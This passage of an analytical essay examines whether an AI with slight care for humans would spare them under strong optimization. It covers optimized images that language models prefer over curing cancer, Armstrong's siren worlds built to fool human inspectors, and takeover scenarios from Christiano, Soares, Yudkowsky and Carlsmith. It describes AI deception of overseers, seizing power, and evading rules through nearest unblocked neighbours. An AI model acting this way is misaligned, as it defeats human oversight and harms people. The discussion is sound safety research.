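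P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two options have averages one unit apart and spreads of 1, the model chooses the better one 76% of the time. The choices were consistent enough for this to work, and more consistent in larger models.

The scores for ordinary conversations are mostly unsurprising. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* page lists +2.30 for a user sharing good personal news, +0.70 for debugging code, and −1.13 for helping with fraud. The lowest score, −1.63, was for users trying to trick the model into breaking its rules, which was lower than the −1.34 for users in a crisis.

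*Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports an interview in which Ren said the team optimized only the model's answer to a question about which of two things it preferred. Each image began as 256-by-256-pixel random noise, and a gradient search adjusted the pixels to raise the preference score. The search requires access to the model's weights, which is why the published examples come from open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen.

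*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a detailed guide to the paper, describes one search with Qwen 2.5 VL 72B. The picture's score started at about −2, passed that of the best natural image by step 75, and levelled off near +4.5 by the end of the 500 steps. To a person, the finished picture still looked like coloured static.

The models described it quite differently. The descriptions on the Center for AI Safety's page include kittens, baby pandas, hearts and smiley faces, a smiling woman with a laughing baby, and a blue-skinned Buddha in a lush garden with deer and butterflies. When the team reversed the search to find the least preferred images, the descriptions included bloody or distorted faces, ants and a worm-like creature. Ren and colleagues advise against much further work of that kind, in case the models can suffer.

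The team then had the models rank 30 images together with 644 written descriptions of events. The images optimized to please ranked above 97% to 100% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends".

A ranking might reflect only how the question was asked, so the team also tested what the models would do. In each of 100 rounds, a model chose one of four unlabelled options and then saw an image from the pool behind it. The four pools held the optimized images, good natural images, poor natural images, and images optimized to be disliked. The model had to try each option once in the first four rounds and could then choose freely.

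| Model | Share of choices that went to the optimized images |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% |
| Choosing at random | 25% |

This resembles the giant egg experiment more than the beetles on their bottles, because a good natural alternative was available every time. But the natural images were only a sample, and an untested picture of real kittens might have narrowed the gap.

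The optimized images also raised the models' average rating of their own happiness from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 and made their free writing more positive. The models' results on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming didn't fall noticeably, so the images weren't just disrupting their processing. The models also carried out more unsafe requests when the researchers offered the images as a reward, though the increase was usually less than 5 percentage points.

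None of this shows that the models enjoyed anything. Williams argues that the measurements don't distinguish pleasure from a preference, a judgement of value or role-play. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that the system might be representing what a helpful assistant would feel. The maximum test requires only a fairly stable preference score, which the models have. A search with no prior produced static that scored higher than every natural image in the comparison. So on images, the study supports Soares and Erdil, using models that know a great deal about kittens and cancer.

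### Which part of the model the search exploited

The models described the static as kittens and laughing babies, which a person might also like to look at, so their preference for it isn't necessarily strange. The simplest explanation is that the search made the part of the model that interprets images misread the static, while the part that ranks what images appear to show worked as usual. This would also explain why the self-ratings and the tone of the writing rose together, since real pictures of kittens might well have the same effect.

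If this is right, the study is partly another demonstration of fooling images. A search that can change anything will raise the score in whatever way is easiest, and altering pixels was easier than finding a better scene. A rich concept gives little protection when the search controls the evidence the concept is applied to. Similarly, a person's sensible views about babies would not protect them if someone could make static look like a baby to them.

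The optimized texts show the preferences more clearly, because the model doesn't have to interpret pixels. Text can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the team used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The result for Qwen 2.5 72B is a text that anyone can understand and most people would call pleasant. It lists small pleasures: sunlight through leaves, children laughing, the smell of fresh bread, grass under bare feet, a loved one's hand, a warm cup of tea.

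The text reads like a summary of what people write about contentment, with everything unpleasant left out, so it is closer to a caricature than to random noise. Since a language model has no feet and can't smell bread, the text doesn't look like the model's own idea of pleasure either.

This result gives Cannell some support. Reinforcement learning on text usually starts from a language model that already writes fluent sentences, and this prior limits the search to high-scoring text that people might write. But the comparison isn't clean, because the image and text searches differed in method as well as material. A longer or less restrained search over text might have ended in gibberish.

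Readable text can still get an absurdly high score. According to the Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 20*, models preferred descriptions of things like a cosy afternoon to curing cancer. The Center's page adds that, in contrived settings, they chose the optimized text over saving a human life. The newsletter concludes that blindly maximizing what AIs prefer is unlikely to lead to outcomes people want.

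That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparisons are hard to interpret. A question about what makes the model happier is about an experience. A person might say that an afternoon with friends feels better than reading a sentence about a cure, but would still give up the afternoon to bring the cure about. The choice over a human life is harder to dismiss, although the models may have treated a contrived question as an exercise with no life at stake.

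The optimized images also had little or no effect on any model other than the one they were made for. This is surprising because pictures altered to fool one classifier often fool others. The result suggests that the static each model ranks highest depends on accidents of its own training, while ordinary preferences, such as liking gratitude and disliking fraud, are much more widely shared. A second model could therefore serve as an easy check on the first. The check would be weaker against a search that targeted both models at once, as Elsayed and colleagues did with ten classifiers.

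The two kinds of favourite would need different corrections. If a model chooses static because it mistakes the static for kittens, learning what the picture really is might be enough to change its choice. It is less clear what a model could learn about a cosy afternoon that would make it rank a cure for cancer higher.

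## Whether knowledge and reflection correct the errors of perception and appetite

People who mistook an altered picture of a dog for a crab saw it for only a fraction of a second, and nobody told them how researchers had made it. Given a minute to compare it with the original photograph, most of them would presumably have worked out what had happened. Their mistake would then be an error of perception, with nothing wrong in their concept of a dog. Rich concepts can be defended in the same way against much of the evidence from people, which may show faults only in detectors and appetites.

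### Perception that ignores what the viewer knows

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a pair of equal horizontal lines, one with inward-pointing arrowheads at its ends and the other with outward-pointing ones. The lines look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* uses the illusion to illustrate informational encapsulation, an idea that the philosopher Jerry Fodor put forward in 1983. Fodor thought that a perceptual system works with considerably less information than the whole person has. A viewer who has measured the lines knows they are equal, but her visual system can't use that knowledge.

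The viewer's belief about the lines draws on everything she knows, including the measurement, and it is correct even though the appearance is wrong. A search for the line that looks longest would exploit the arrowheads, but a search for the line she would judge longest after measuring would have to find a long line.

Many researchers now reject Fodor's view that perception is encapsulated, or sealed off from belief, because experiments seem to show beliefs influencing perception. Clarke's (2020) *Cognitive penetration and informational encapsulation* argues that such influence need not conflict with encapsulation. McCauley and Henrich's (2006) *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability* raised another possibility against Fodor, that years of experience might change perception even where learning a single fact can't. Psychologists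 had long suspected that where people grow up affects how they see such illusions. Amir and Firestone's (2025) *Is visual perception WEIRD?* disputes this for the Müller-Lyer lines. Part of its evidence, according to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*, is that the illusion also works with curved lines or with dots alone.

Whoever is right about this, the defence of rich concepts depends only on the fact that measuring the lines corrects the belief, even though the appearance stays the same.

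Errors caused by altered photographs are easier to correct than the Müller-Lyer illusion. According to Elsayed's slides, the photographs' effect mostly vanishes when people look for longer, but looking longer at the Müller-Lyer lines doesn't help. The viewer needs a ruler, which works because the arrowheads don't affect it. If someone had tampered with the ruler too, she would have a false belief as well as a false impression, and her sound concept of length wouldn't help her. Something like this probably happened to the language models that described static as kittens. So knowledge protects a person only if some of it comes from a source that the search hasn't affected.

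Knowledge has been less effective at correcting errors of appetite than errors of perception, since it didn't stop people from overeating in Hall's ward or buying flat-faced dogs. These people may still pass the considered-judgement test, which depends on what they conclude rather than what they do.

### Refusing a life of perfect pleasure

An ideal test of whether reflection can overrule an appetite would offer people the most pleasant option possible, tell them exactly what is wrong with it, and let them choose. A thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974 and revised in 1989 comes closest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a machine that can give a person any experience she wants, such as writing a great poem, or loving someone and being loved in return. Once inside, she won't remember having entered, so it will all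 seem real. Other people can use machines too, so nobody needs her to stay outside and help. Would she go in for the rest of her life?

Nozick expected most people to refuse the machine. In *The Experience Machine* he suggested that we may want to live our own lives "in contact with reality". If he is right, people judge a life by more than how good it feels, and the most pleasant life possible can fail to meet their standard.

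In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave 79 first-year students Nozick's 1974 experience machine scenario, and 66 of them preferred reality. This may reflect status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has. Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation with a scenario in which you are already in the machine. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, apologizes for a mix-up, and tells you that your brain has been in a machine all along and your whole life has been a computer program. He then asks whether you want to be unplugged.

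De Brigard gave three versions of this question to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. The table shows their answers along with those from two later surveys about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality.

| Situation | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Living in reality, with an offer of Nozick's machine | 79 | 84% |
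| Already in the machine, with no details about real life | 24 | 54% |
| Already in the machine, and really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Already in the machine, and really in a maximum-security prison | 24 | 13% |
| Boris, if the machine was far more enjoyable | About 80 | 45% |
| Boris, if both were equally enjoyable | 81 | 90% |

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) concluded that people's reluctance to enter Nozick's machine is not evidence that they value being in touch with reality. His data don't fully support this. If people cared only about keeping the life they have, about 84% of those asked to imagine they were already in the machine should have chosen to stay when given no details about their real life, but only 46% did. The comparison is rough, because the samples were small and De Brigard never gave his students Nozick's original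 question. But it suggests that status quo bias is only part of the explanation, and a preference for reality could well be another part.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking students what would be best for Boris himself, and a small majority chose the machine for him. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) points out that the machine also made Boris much happier, so these students might value reality but value pleasure more. When Rowland made the two lives equally pleasant, 73 of 81 people chose reality.

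The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland gave people no way of saying that the two lives were equally good, but he also asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Its more serious objection is that when pleasure is equal, even a slight suspicion that reality matters is enough to decide the question. The 90% therefore measures how many people give reality some weight, and the 45% how many think it outweighs a great deal of pleasure.

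In Weijers's survey, 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that contradicted its description, such as a worry that it might break down. Another 10% seemed to imagine something more frightening than Nozick had described. Excluding all of these answers leaves about 37 refusals and 13 acceptances, still a ratio of nearly three to one.

A later survey suggests that many people value reality for the company of real family and friends. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, offered 140 American adults a machine that included enhanced versions of all their favourite people, and 58% turned it down. He told another 101 that their family and friends had already entered their own machines and were permanently out of reach, and only 32% of them turned it down.

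The machine offered the same pleasures both times. If people judged company only by how it feels, it wouldn't matter where their real family was. They evidently wanted the actual people, and found reality much less appealing once those people had left it. Some may instead have reasoned that a machine good enough for their whole family must be safe. The result is still some of the best evidence that people apply rich concepts when they choose, because the simulated friends would look and sound at least as good as the real ones to any detector.

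De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, replies that people already find meaning in simulated places such as Second Life, an online virtual world. But the other users of Second Life are real people, so this may show only that friendships can survive in a simulated setting.

Less encouragingly, the answers depend heavily on how researchers word the question, and training in careful thought doesn't seem to help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2018 study by Löhr in which philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the experience machine thought experiment, and misread its terms about as often. If small changes in a description can shift considered judgements this much by accident, someone trying to shift them could presumably shift them further.

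### Searching for what a judge will approve

A person's approval after careful examination can be stronger or weaker, so a search can optimize for it like any other score. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described where that might lead in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*.

He imagined an evil AI whose builders have constrained it. It must design possible futures, show them to human inspectors, and honestly bring about whichever one they approve. It can choose only which futures to present. It would therefore design a siren world, which inspectors find irresistible but which hides terrible suffering at a level of complexity no human can reach.

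Armstrong's siren world looks complicated and rather frightening at first, with a hint of something worth investigating. As the inspector digs deeper, he seems to learn about his own values, and every doubt leads to a new insight that confirms how good the world is.

More careful inspection doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong counts everything the inspector would do as part of the inspection criteria, including follow-up questions, summary measures and clever schemes for finding out what is going on. All of this is still far simpler than a universe, so much can stay hidden. If the inspectors add an automatic check, the search will select for worlds that pass the check and then convince the inspector.

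The evil AI only illustrates the point. If siren worlds are possible at all, an unlimited search for the most convincing world could find one that nobody designed. One objection is that good worlds should greatly outnumber siren worlds, because it is easier to make people happy than to torture them and conceal it. Armstrong responds with the marketing world, which hides nothing terrible but is built entirely to seem good. Free and happy people don't spend their time proving their happiness to visitors, so puppets that do whatever impresses an inspector will score higher.

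His remedy is to search less hard, accepting any world that seems really good instead of insisting on the best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one random world in a million is acceptable and one in 10¹⁵ is a siren that outscores everything else.

| Worlds examined | Chance that at least one is acceptable | Chance that the highest-scoring one is a siren |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in a trillion |
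| 1 million | 63% | 1 in a billion |
| 33.6 million | Nearly 100% | 1 in 30 million |
| 1 trillion | Nearly 100% | 0.1% |
| 10¹⁵ | Nearly 100% | 63% |
| 10¹⁶ | Nearly 100% | Over 99.9% |

The row with 33.6 million worlds follows one of Armstrong's suggestions, which is to consider only the 2²⁵ futures that could result from 25 important yes-or-no decisions. He requires that none of these decisions switch on an AI that itself optimizes for approval. Someone who stops at the first acceptable world does better still, because her chance of ending up with a siren is one in a billion no matter how many worlds she could have examined.

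On these numbers, a wide range of searches are strong enough to find something good but too weak to find a siren. The real range could be much narrower, because nobody knows how rare either kind of world is. Armstrong guessed that finding a good world by chance would take at least a trillion tries. The table doesn't apply to a designer who works backwards from the judge's criteria, as the evil AI does, because they don't have to find a siren by chance.

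One reader asked how anybody could search through whole universes, given the computing power it would take. Armstrong replied that the problem also arises on a smaller scale, whenever an AI simulates the results of its choice and a person glances at them and approves. The same reader asked why anyone would let an AI propose futures if they couldn't trust it to explain in words what it had learned about goodness. Armstrong took this as another argument against relying on an AI that is constrained but not friendly. Another reader doubted the remedy of settling for a random world that looks acceptable. If the inspection criteria leave out something important, accepting a lower score on them doesn't put it back, and the random world may be no better in that respect. This seems right, though settling for "good enough" still protects people from an over-strong search.

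### Arguments that are wrong but persuasive

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, came to a similar worry through the research on image classifiers. Human minds are partly a collection of learned systems that nobody designed with much foresight, so they may well have the same weaknesses as the classifiers. Dai had assumed that human values were mostly sound, with occasional bugs in rare cases. The comparison suggested that they make sense only in a small range of possible situations and fail almost everywhere else.

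On this view, an AI could do harm while sincerely trying to help. By looking for whatever we most want or like, it would in effect be searching for adversarial examples to our values. It could offer us new things as hard to resist as the most addictive video games, change our circumstances faster than our moral thinking can keep up, or produce moral arguments that are false but extremely convincing. Dai thinks attackers have the advantage because anyone can check whether a person has been persuaded, while it isn't clear how to tell manipulation from useful information.

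One safety researcher thought the comparison between people and image classifiers was weaker than it looks. People can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they don't know, which should help them notice when something is off. Their snap judgements about value may well be useless in unfamiliar settings, but they have used explicit reasoning to cope with a world very different from the one they evolved in. Image classifiers, by contrast, fail on pictures almost identical to ones they classify correctly.

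Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that we feel confused when they disagree. But Dai argued that sometimes both are wrong in the same direction, as when someone badly wants a conclusion to be true, and sometimes we are confident enough in one to override the other. Dai cited Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as cases in which people had exploited these weaknesses in others, and expected a stronger search to exploit them more effectively.

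These examples show that false arguments can persuade large numbers of people, often for years. They don't show that some argument would persuade nearly anyone, since plenty of people heard the same propaganda and rejected it. The image and food experiments don't settle the matter either, because none of them searched for something that people would still accept after learning the facts. Their results are evidence that human detectors and appetites can be fooled. The claim that human reflection can be fooled in the same way rests on a reasonable analogy and on the fact that nobody has yet searched hard for something that would fool it.

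### What could make a human judgement wrong

One of Dai's readers asked how a person's values could be vulnerable to adversarial examples. When a classifier labels a panda a gibbon, we know it is wrong because people say so. But if people's considered judgement is the standard for what is good, then whatever they rate highest is best, even if it is the siren world.

Dai first answered that our preferences may be more or less random outside the familiar region, and that it would be wrong to treat random preferences as someone's real values. The reader expected to feel indifferent between two incomprehensible situations, not to rank them at random. Dai then suggested that our values apply to our mental models of the physical world rather than to the world directly, so we can't evaluate a situation that is too alien for us to model. Any preference produced by random extrapolation would be about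 as arbitrary as one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. Indifference would be fairly safe, since a search would have no preference to optimize for, but situations we think we understand are dangerous.

We can't identify errors just by looking for unusual preferences, because the best example of some categories is an ideal that lies far from the average. For "things to eat on a diet", a food with fewer calories is a better example, so the best one may have fewer than anything the dieter normally eats. But if calories were all that mattered, the best choice would be a glass of water. Water is a poor choice because a dieter also has to eat, which the calorie count leaves out, not because it is extreme.

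To say when a favourite is an error, we need some other standard. Three obvious candidates are what the person would conclude later with more facts, what other people think, and facts about the object. We can try each on a doughnut and on a photograph of a dog that a robust network has altered so that most viewers call it a crab.

Judging again later, with more facts, corrects errors of both perception and appetite fairly well. A viewer who sees the original photograph will probably say that someone has altered a picture of a dog. A person who learns how much people overeat on a diet of soft, energy-dense food will probably conclude that doughnuts are fine as a treat but bad as a staple. But whoever chooses which facts she hears, and in what order, can influence her conclusion even as she learns more, as with Armstrong's inspector.

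Facts about how our values evolved could also unsettle much more than a taste for doughnuts. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, discusses arguments that natural selection has shaped some of our values in a way that discredits them. If a liking for sugar spread because sugar was scarce, we have a reason not to trust it as a guide to diet now. But selection presumably shaped parents' love for their children too, and few parents would love their children less on learning this. Dale and Saad say that such arguments recommend drastic revisions to human values. A person who accepted all the implications of these arguments might reach conclusions she would now regard as mistaken.

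If agreement with other people is the standard, the altered dog is a crab, because most viewers call it one, and the people who still see a dog are wrong. Reznik and colleagues had good reason to use human agreement to grade networks, but it can't reveal an error that most humans share. It is better at revealing errors peculiar to one individual, such as the static that only one language model strongly favored.

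Nearly everyone agrees that doughnuts taste good, but that isn't evidence about whether we should live on them. Most people would also agree that nobody should, but they know this because somebody studied the effects of diet. A poll taken before those studies might have gone the other way.

Fodor's work supports both the defence of the fooled eye and the answer that facts about the object determine whether a judgement is correct. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, he held that concepts get their content from certain relations to things in the world. On a view like this, "dog" refers to dogs no matter how many people a picture fools, so even a unanimous judgement can be false.

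This is the best standard for the doughnut. Researchers can measure its calories and the effects of eating such food for two weeks, and neither measurement depends on how it tastes. They still have to decide whether to judge it as a staple or as an emergency ration.

The photograph is a harder case. The camera was pointing at a dog, which is a reason to answer "dog". But if the search has in effect painted in a small crab, the viewers who said "crab" were right too. What a picture shows depends partly on what people see in it, so we can't determine the answer from the pixels alone. Altered pictures are therefore an awkward test of whether human concepts fail. A wax apple would be a fairer test, because we can cut it open to check whether it is a real apple.

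Closer inspection may not settle what makes a life or a world good. Nozick and someone who thinks that only pleasure matters could agree on every fact about how the experience machine works and still disagree about whether Boris should get in. Unless we can discover moral facts in some other way, we can only appeal to more human judgement, either Boris's own after further thought or other people's. A siren world is designed to win over that judgement.

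## What the evidence implies for an AI that cares slightly about humans

A siren world has to win over human judges. An AI that had already taken control wouldn't need anyone's approval, so what happened to people would depend on its own preferences and its own concept of a person. The argument that slight care wouldn't protect us runs as follows:

1. An AI trained on human data ends up with a weak preference that involves people.
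2. It becomes powerful enough to choose among a vast number of ways of satisfying that preference.
3. The option that fits its concept best, or most cheaply, doesn't contain flourishing humans.
4. It therefore chooses something else, and its slight care does not protect us.

The evidence from animals, people and networks bears on step 3 and hardly at all on the others. The giant egg, the fooling images of 2014 and the static that language models ranked above a cure for cancer all show that a scoring process can give a high score to something no informed person would accept. Flat-faced dogs are a milder case, in which the animals people prefer are alive and recognizable but unwell. None of this is evidence about whether an AI will care about people at all, or whether it will ever have so many options.

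Step 3 also mentions resource use, which the experiments didn't test, since the gulls didn't have to spend resources to get their eggs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flourishing person scores 1 on the AI's concept and takes 1,000 units of resources, while a crude simulation of a contented person scores 0.6 and takes 1 unit. A million units could support 1,000 people, for a total score of 1,000, or a million simulations, for a total of 600,000. This concept has no degenerate maximum, because real people get the top score, but an AI that adds up scores would still choose the simulations.

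### How little it would cost to spare people

In comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth livable might slow its expansion by about a month, a tiny loss for something that could go on to use the resources of other galaxies. Even a very weak wish to keep people alive could therefore be enough for it to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks people would spend far more than that on many causes, including treating fictional characters well.

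In another exchange, with Soares, Christiano said that by "kindness" he meant caring a little about whether the weak creatures that actually exist get what they want. People care slightly about actual cows. If they only liked how cows look, "highly optimized cow-shaped objects" could satisfy them better. If an AI cared about us in this way, step 3 would fail, because a facsimile of a person would not satisfy its preference.

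He gave several reasons to expect some kindness in AI. Humans are the only minds of their kind that anyone has observed, and they devote more than a millionth of their resources to kindness. Nothing selects strongly against such small amounts. A mind with a large jumble of preferences has many chances for one of them to be kind. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and reward the AIs for seeming kind.

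Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause was AIs fighting each other, because an AI at war may badly need resources that would hardly matter to it in peacetime. His estimate of how much an AI would give up by sparing humans therefore assumes that the AI is fairly secure. One reader of the exchange pointed out that people spend much more on meat, cheese and eggs than on protecting animals. Slight care helps only if the AI has no stronger preference that harms the same creatures, and Christiano had deliberately set aside the possibility of such a preference.

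### What "kindness" would have to mean

Soares accepted that people alive today might well have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in exactly the right way. He preferred to call this "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" carried too many associations. But he considered the idea underdefined, since a person's preferences could be what she says she wants, what her behaviour suggests she wants, or what she would want after much learning and reflection. An AI might grant everyone's wishes in a way that only the most careful people would survive unharmed. It is also unclear whether an AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

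He also doubted that humans have the kind of care Christiano described. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but if he could, he would rather spend it satisfying them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship. An agent may therefore devote no resources to a preference, even one that takes few to satisfy, if it could use them for something similar that it values more.

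Christiano replied that ordinary people who found that some creatures hated their help would try a different kind of help, and that they could avoid killing the creatures without a theory of what the creatures would want after ideal reflection. Soares had in mind a slower process, in which the creatures endorse each change as it comes but end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. By the end of the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely than before that an AI would keep people and warp them in some direction it prefers, rather than kill them.

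Christiano seems right about survival. People can say that they don't want to die, and an AI that cared at all about their wishes would be unlikely to misread this. His answer is less convincing about what would happen over centuries, because the AI's earlier help would have shaped each generation it consulted. Asking people stops being a good check if the AI is also changing what they will say, which is how siren worlds pass inspection.

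### Evolution's misses

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training an AI doesn't give it the goals its developers intended. Their main comparison is with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who passed on their genes but gave us tastes for sugar, fat and salt rather than a wish to have descendants. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online supplement, explains that it was easier for genes to connect a sweet taste to pleasure than to build in a concept of nutrition. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that the small gap between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them grew large once people could make Oreos and Doritos.

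Low-calorie sweeteners are a better example of a degenerate maximum than Oreos, because they can satisfy the taste for sugar while supplying almost no energy, whereas an Oreo does supply energy. The feeding trials complicate the supplement's claim that our tastiest foods are bad for us, because people in Hall's ward overate without reporting that they liked the food much more. Food is therefore good evidence that an old response can work badly in new conditions, but weaker evidence that people were drawn to whatever tasted best.

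The book also uses ice cream to argue that such preferences are hard to predict. Aliens who knew that humans had evolved to like fat, sugar and salt might expect us to crave bear fat with honey and salt flakes. *And it was surprisingly good* describes serving rendered bear fat this way to about ten people at a gathering of bloggers, six of whom filled in a survey. Three rated ice cream higher, two rated the bear fat higher and one gave both full marks. Both averaged 8.5 out of 10.

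This evidence comes from a tiny group of volunteers who compared a novelty in front of them with ice cream they remembered. Yudkowsky asked why nobody was selling the food if it was so good, and others answered that bears are hard to farm. Even so, the aliens would have been fairly close about what people like, though wrong about what shops sell. Someone who knew how an AI had been trained might likewise predict roughly what it would enjoy but not what it would build, which matters more to the people living alongside it.

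### Many readings of one phrase

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from its training text at random, but for the sake of argument they imagine one that does and spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Or it might save matter by digitizing everyone's brain and then leave the digital people alone, letting a few become permanent dictators.

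They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and most aren't degenerate maxima. In the world of the 2020s, real people live and get some of what they want, but the AI's idea of freedom differs from ours. This kind of failure doesn't require a search, and better behaviour at the extremes wouldn't prevent it, so the evidence from gulls and fooling images has little bearing on it. The digital world is closer to the argument about resources, because there the AI chooses whatever uses the fewest resources while still counting, by its own standard, as a person.

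The supplement also argues that an AI's other preferences would distort a slight preference for preserving humans. People who want to preserve nature might still, if they could, get rid of parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change things about us.

Yudkowsky comes closer to step 3 in a comment that Joe Carlsmith quotes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He expects training to get some parts of an AI's goals roughly right on familiar cases, but he expects whatever maximizes those parts outside training to be very different from what the developers hoped for. The experiments on image classifiers directly support this for detectors that sort pictures, but it is less clear how far the result applies to preferences.

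### Concepts that arrive early

Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, points out that evolution could not have aimed our motives at reproductive success, because until recently no human had that concept. A language model, by contrast, learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from huge amounts of human writing before developers start shaping its behaviour, so its motives can be based on these concepts.

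The supplement's page *If AIs are trained on human data* answers this objection with "Yes, but this doesn't help much." A model has to know about love to predict what people write about it, but it doesn't have to love anyone. Another page, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, compares this to predicting what drunk people will say, which a person can do while sober.

The same page gives a reason to think evolution was more likely than AI training to produce kindness. A human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to specify every situation in which lying is advantageous, so the simplest way for genes to make someone look like a good friend was to make them a good friend. Training adjusts billions or trillions of weights directly, so a model has room for many separate habits that look friendly in the situations developers test.

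This is a reasonable guess, but Christiano thinks explanations of this kind are poorly supported. By his count, Yudkowsky had named about ten accidents of human history that encouraged kindness. If ten influences each contributed a little, we should expect other minds to have influences of their own, and the human result looks less like a fluke. The differences between evolution and training also weaken the book's main comparison. If gradient descent is too unlike natural selection to produce friendship as evolution did, then evolution's failures with food are a less reliable guide to what gradient descent will produce instead.

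*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes dogs as a closer comparison, because breeders choose which behaviour to reward, as AI developers do. Over thousands of years this has produced animals that rarely attack people unprovoked. A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares answered a similar argument with the example of tigers. Their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection hid tigers from their prey but left them bright orange to human eyes. He argued that training likewise controls only what the developers measure. A critic replied that what they don't measure doesn't vary freely, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules that fit their data. It is still unclear whether the simplest rule is the one the developers wanted.

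Step 3 could be true even if an AI's motives did use human concepts. The language models that preferred static to good news had also learned human concepts. Learning them makes it more likely that an AI's preference is about people at all, but it doesn't guarantee that whatever scores highest as a "person" is actually a person.

### Caring about particular people

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* concedes that superintelligent dogs might not be safe. They might replace us with ideal owners, who would love them and play with them more than any human could. But whether a dog would accept the replacement depends on whether it wants the best possible owner or its own owner, Anna. If it wants Anna, it would refuse even a better owner, because that owner isn't her.

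An AI that cares about people in general can choose from every possible person, but one that cares about Anna can choose only among things that might happen to her. This rules out both an improved copy of her and the million low-compute simulations. Humans often have preferences about particular people. In Weijers's survey, people became much more willing to enter the experience machine once their real families could not be reached, although the machine offered convincing copies either way.

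An AI could care about Anna in this way without knowing her, because the kindness Christiano described is a general concern for whoever already exists. But it doesn't obviously cover children who haven't been born yet. Soares described the best outcome of this sort as a small and ultimately childless future.

A preference for particular people rules out the easiest substitutes for them, but it leaves the AI a lot of freedom in how it treats the originals. Many people are unsure that a digital copy of them would be them. An AI without such doubts could scan someone, dispose of her body and consider her safe. It could also alter her a little at a time. To rule this out, the AI would need roughly our idea of what it takes to remain the same person, and people don't fully agree about that themselves.

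### Rules about how to act

Some human values restrict how people act rather than call for bringing anything into existence. An honest person checks each action she considers and rejects the dishonest ones. She refuses to tell a lie now even if refusing means she will tell five lies later, because she isn't trying to produce the most honest possible world, or even to minimize her own lies.

Carlsmith hopes that AIs can treat seizing power in the same way. He compares this to recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs, which takes a less accurate concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible. When people ask ChatGPT for such an image, it draws an ordinary cat. But Carlsmith thinks a gradient search would be a better test, since the image a model draws may not be the one it would rate most cat-like, just as people don't necessarily know what tastes best to them.

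He also imagines an AI that follows "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. People could still rely on this AI if those cases rarely come up, or if its behaviour in them is odd but harmless. Similarly, two humans who disagree about a few strange cases of lying can usually trust each other.

Pessimists usually reply that an AI with a goal will look for a way around its rules. If it has a rule against lying, it may find a plan that achieves the same result without anything it counts as a lie. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, and Carlsmith takes it seriously.

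Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all possible plans are harmful, and that the AI's rule allows every harmless plan and, by mistake, one in ten million harmful ones. If harmful plans serve the AI's goal no better than harmless ones, the chance that it chooses a harmful plan is about one in ten million, however many plans it considers. But if every harmful plan serves the goal better than every harmless one, the AI chooses a harmful plan whenever the rule allows one. The chance of this is about 1 in 200,000 when it considers 100 plans, 5% when it considers a million, and nearly 100% when it considers a billion.

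A rule can fail under a powerful search even though nothing is maximizing the rule itself, if the search serves a goal that rewards the rule's mistakes. An AI that earns money on someone's behalf has such a goal because fraud is often profitable, while an AI that answers chemistry questions usually doesn't.

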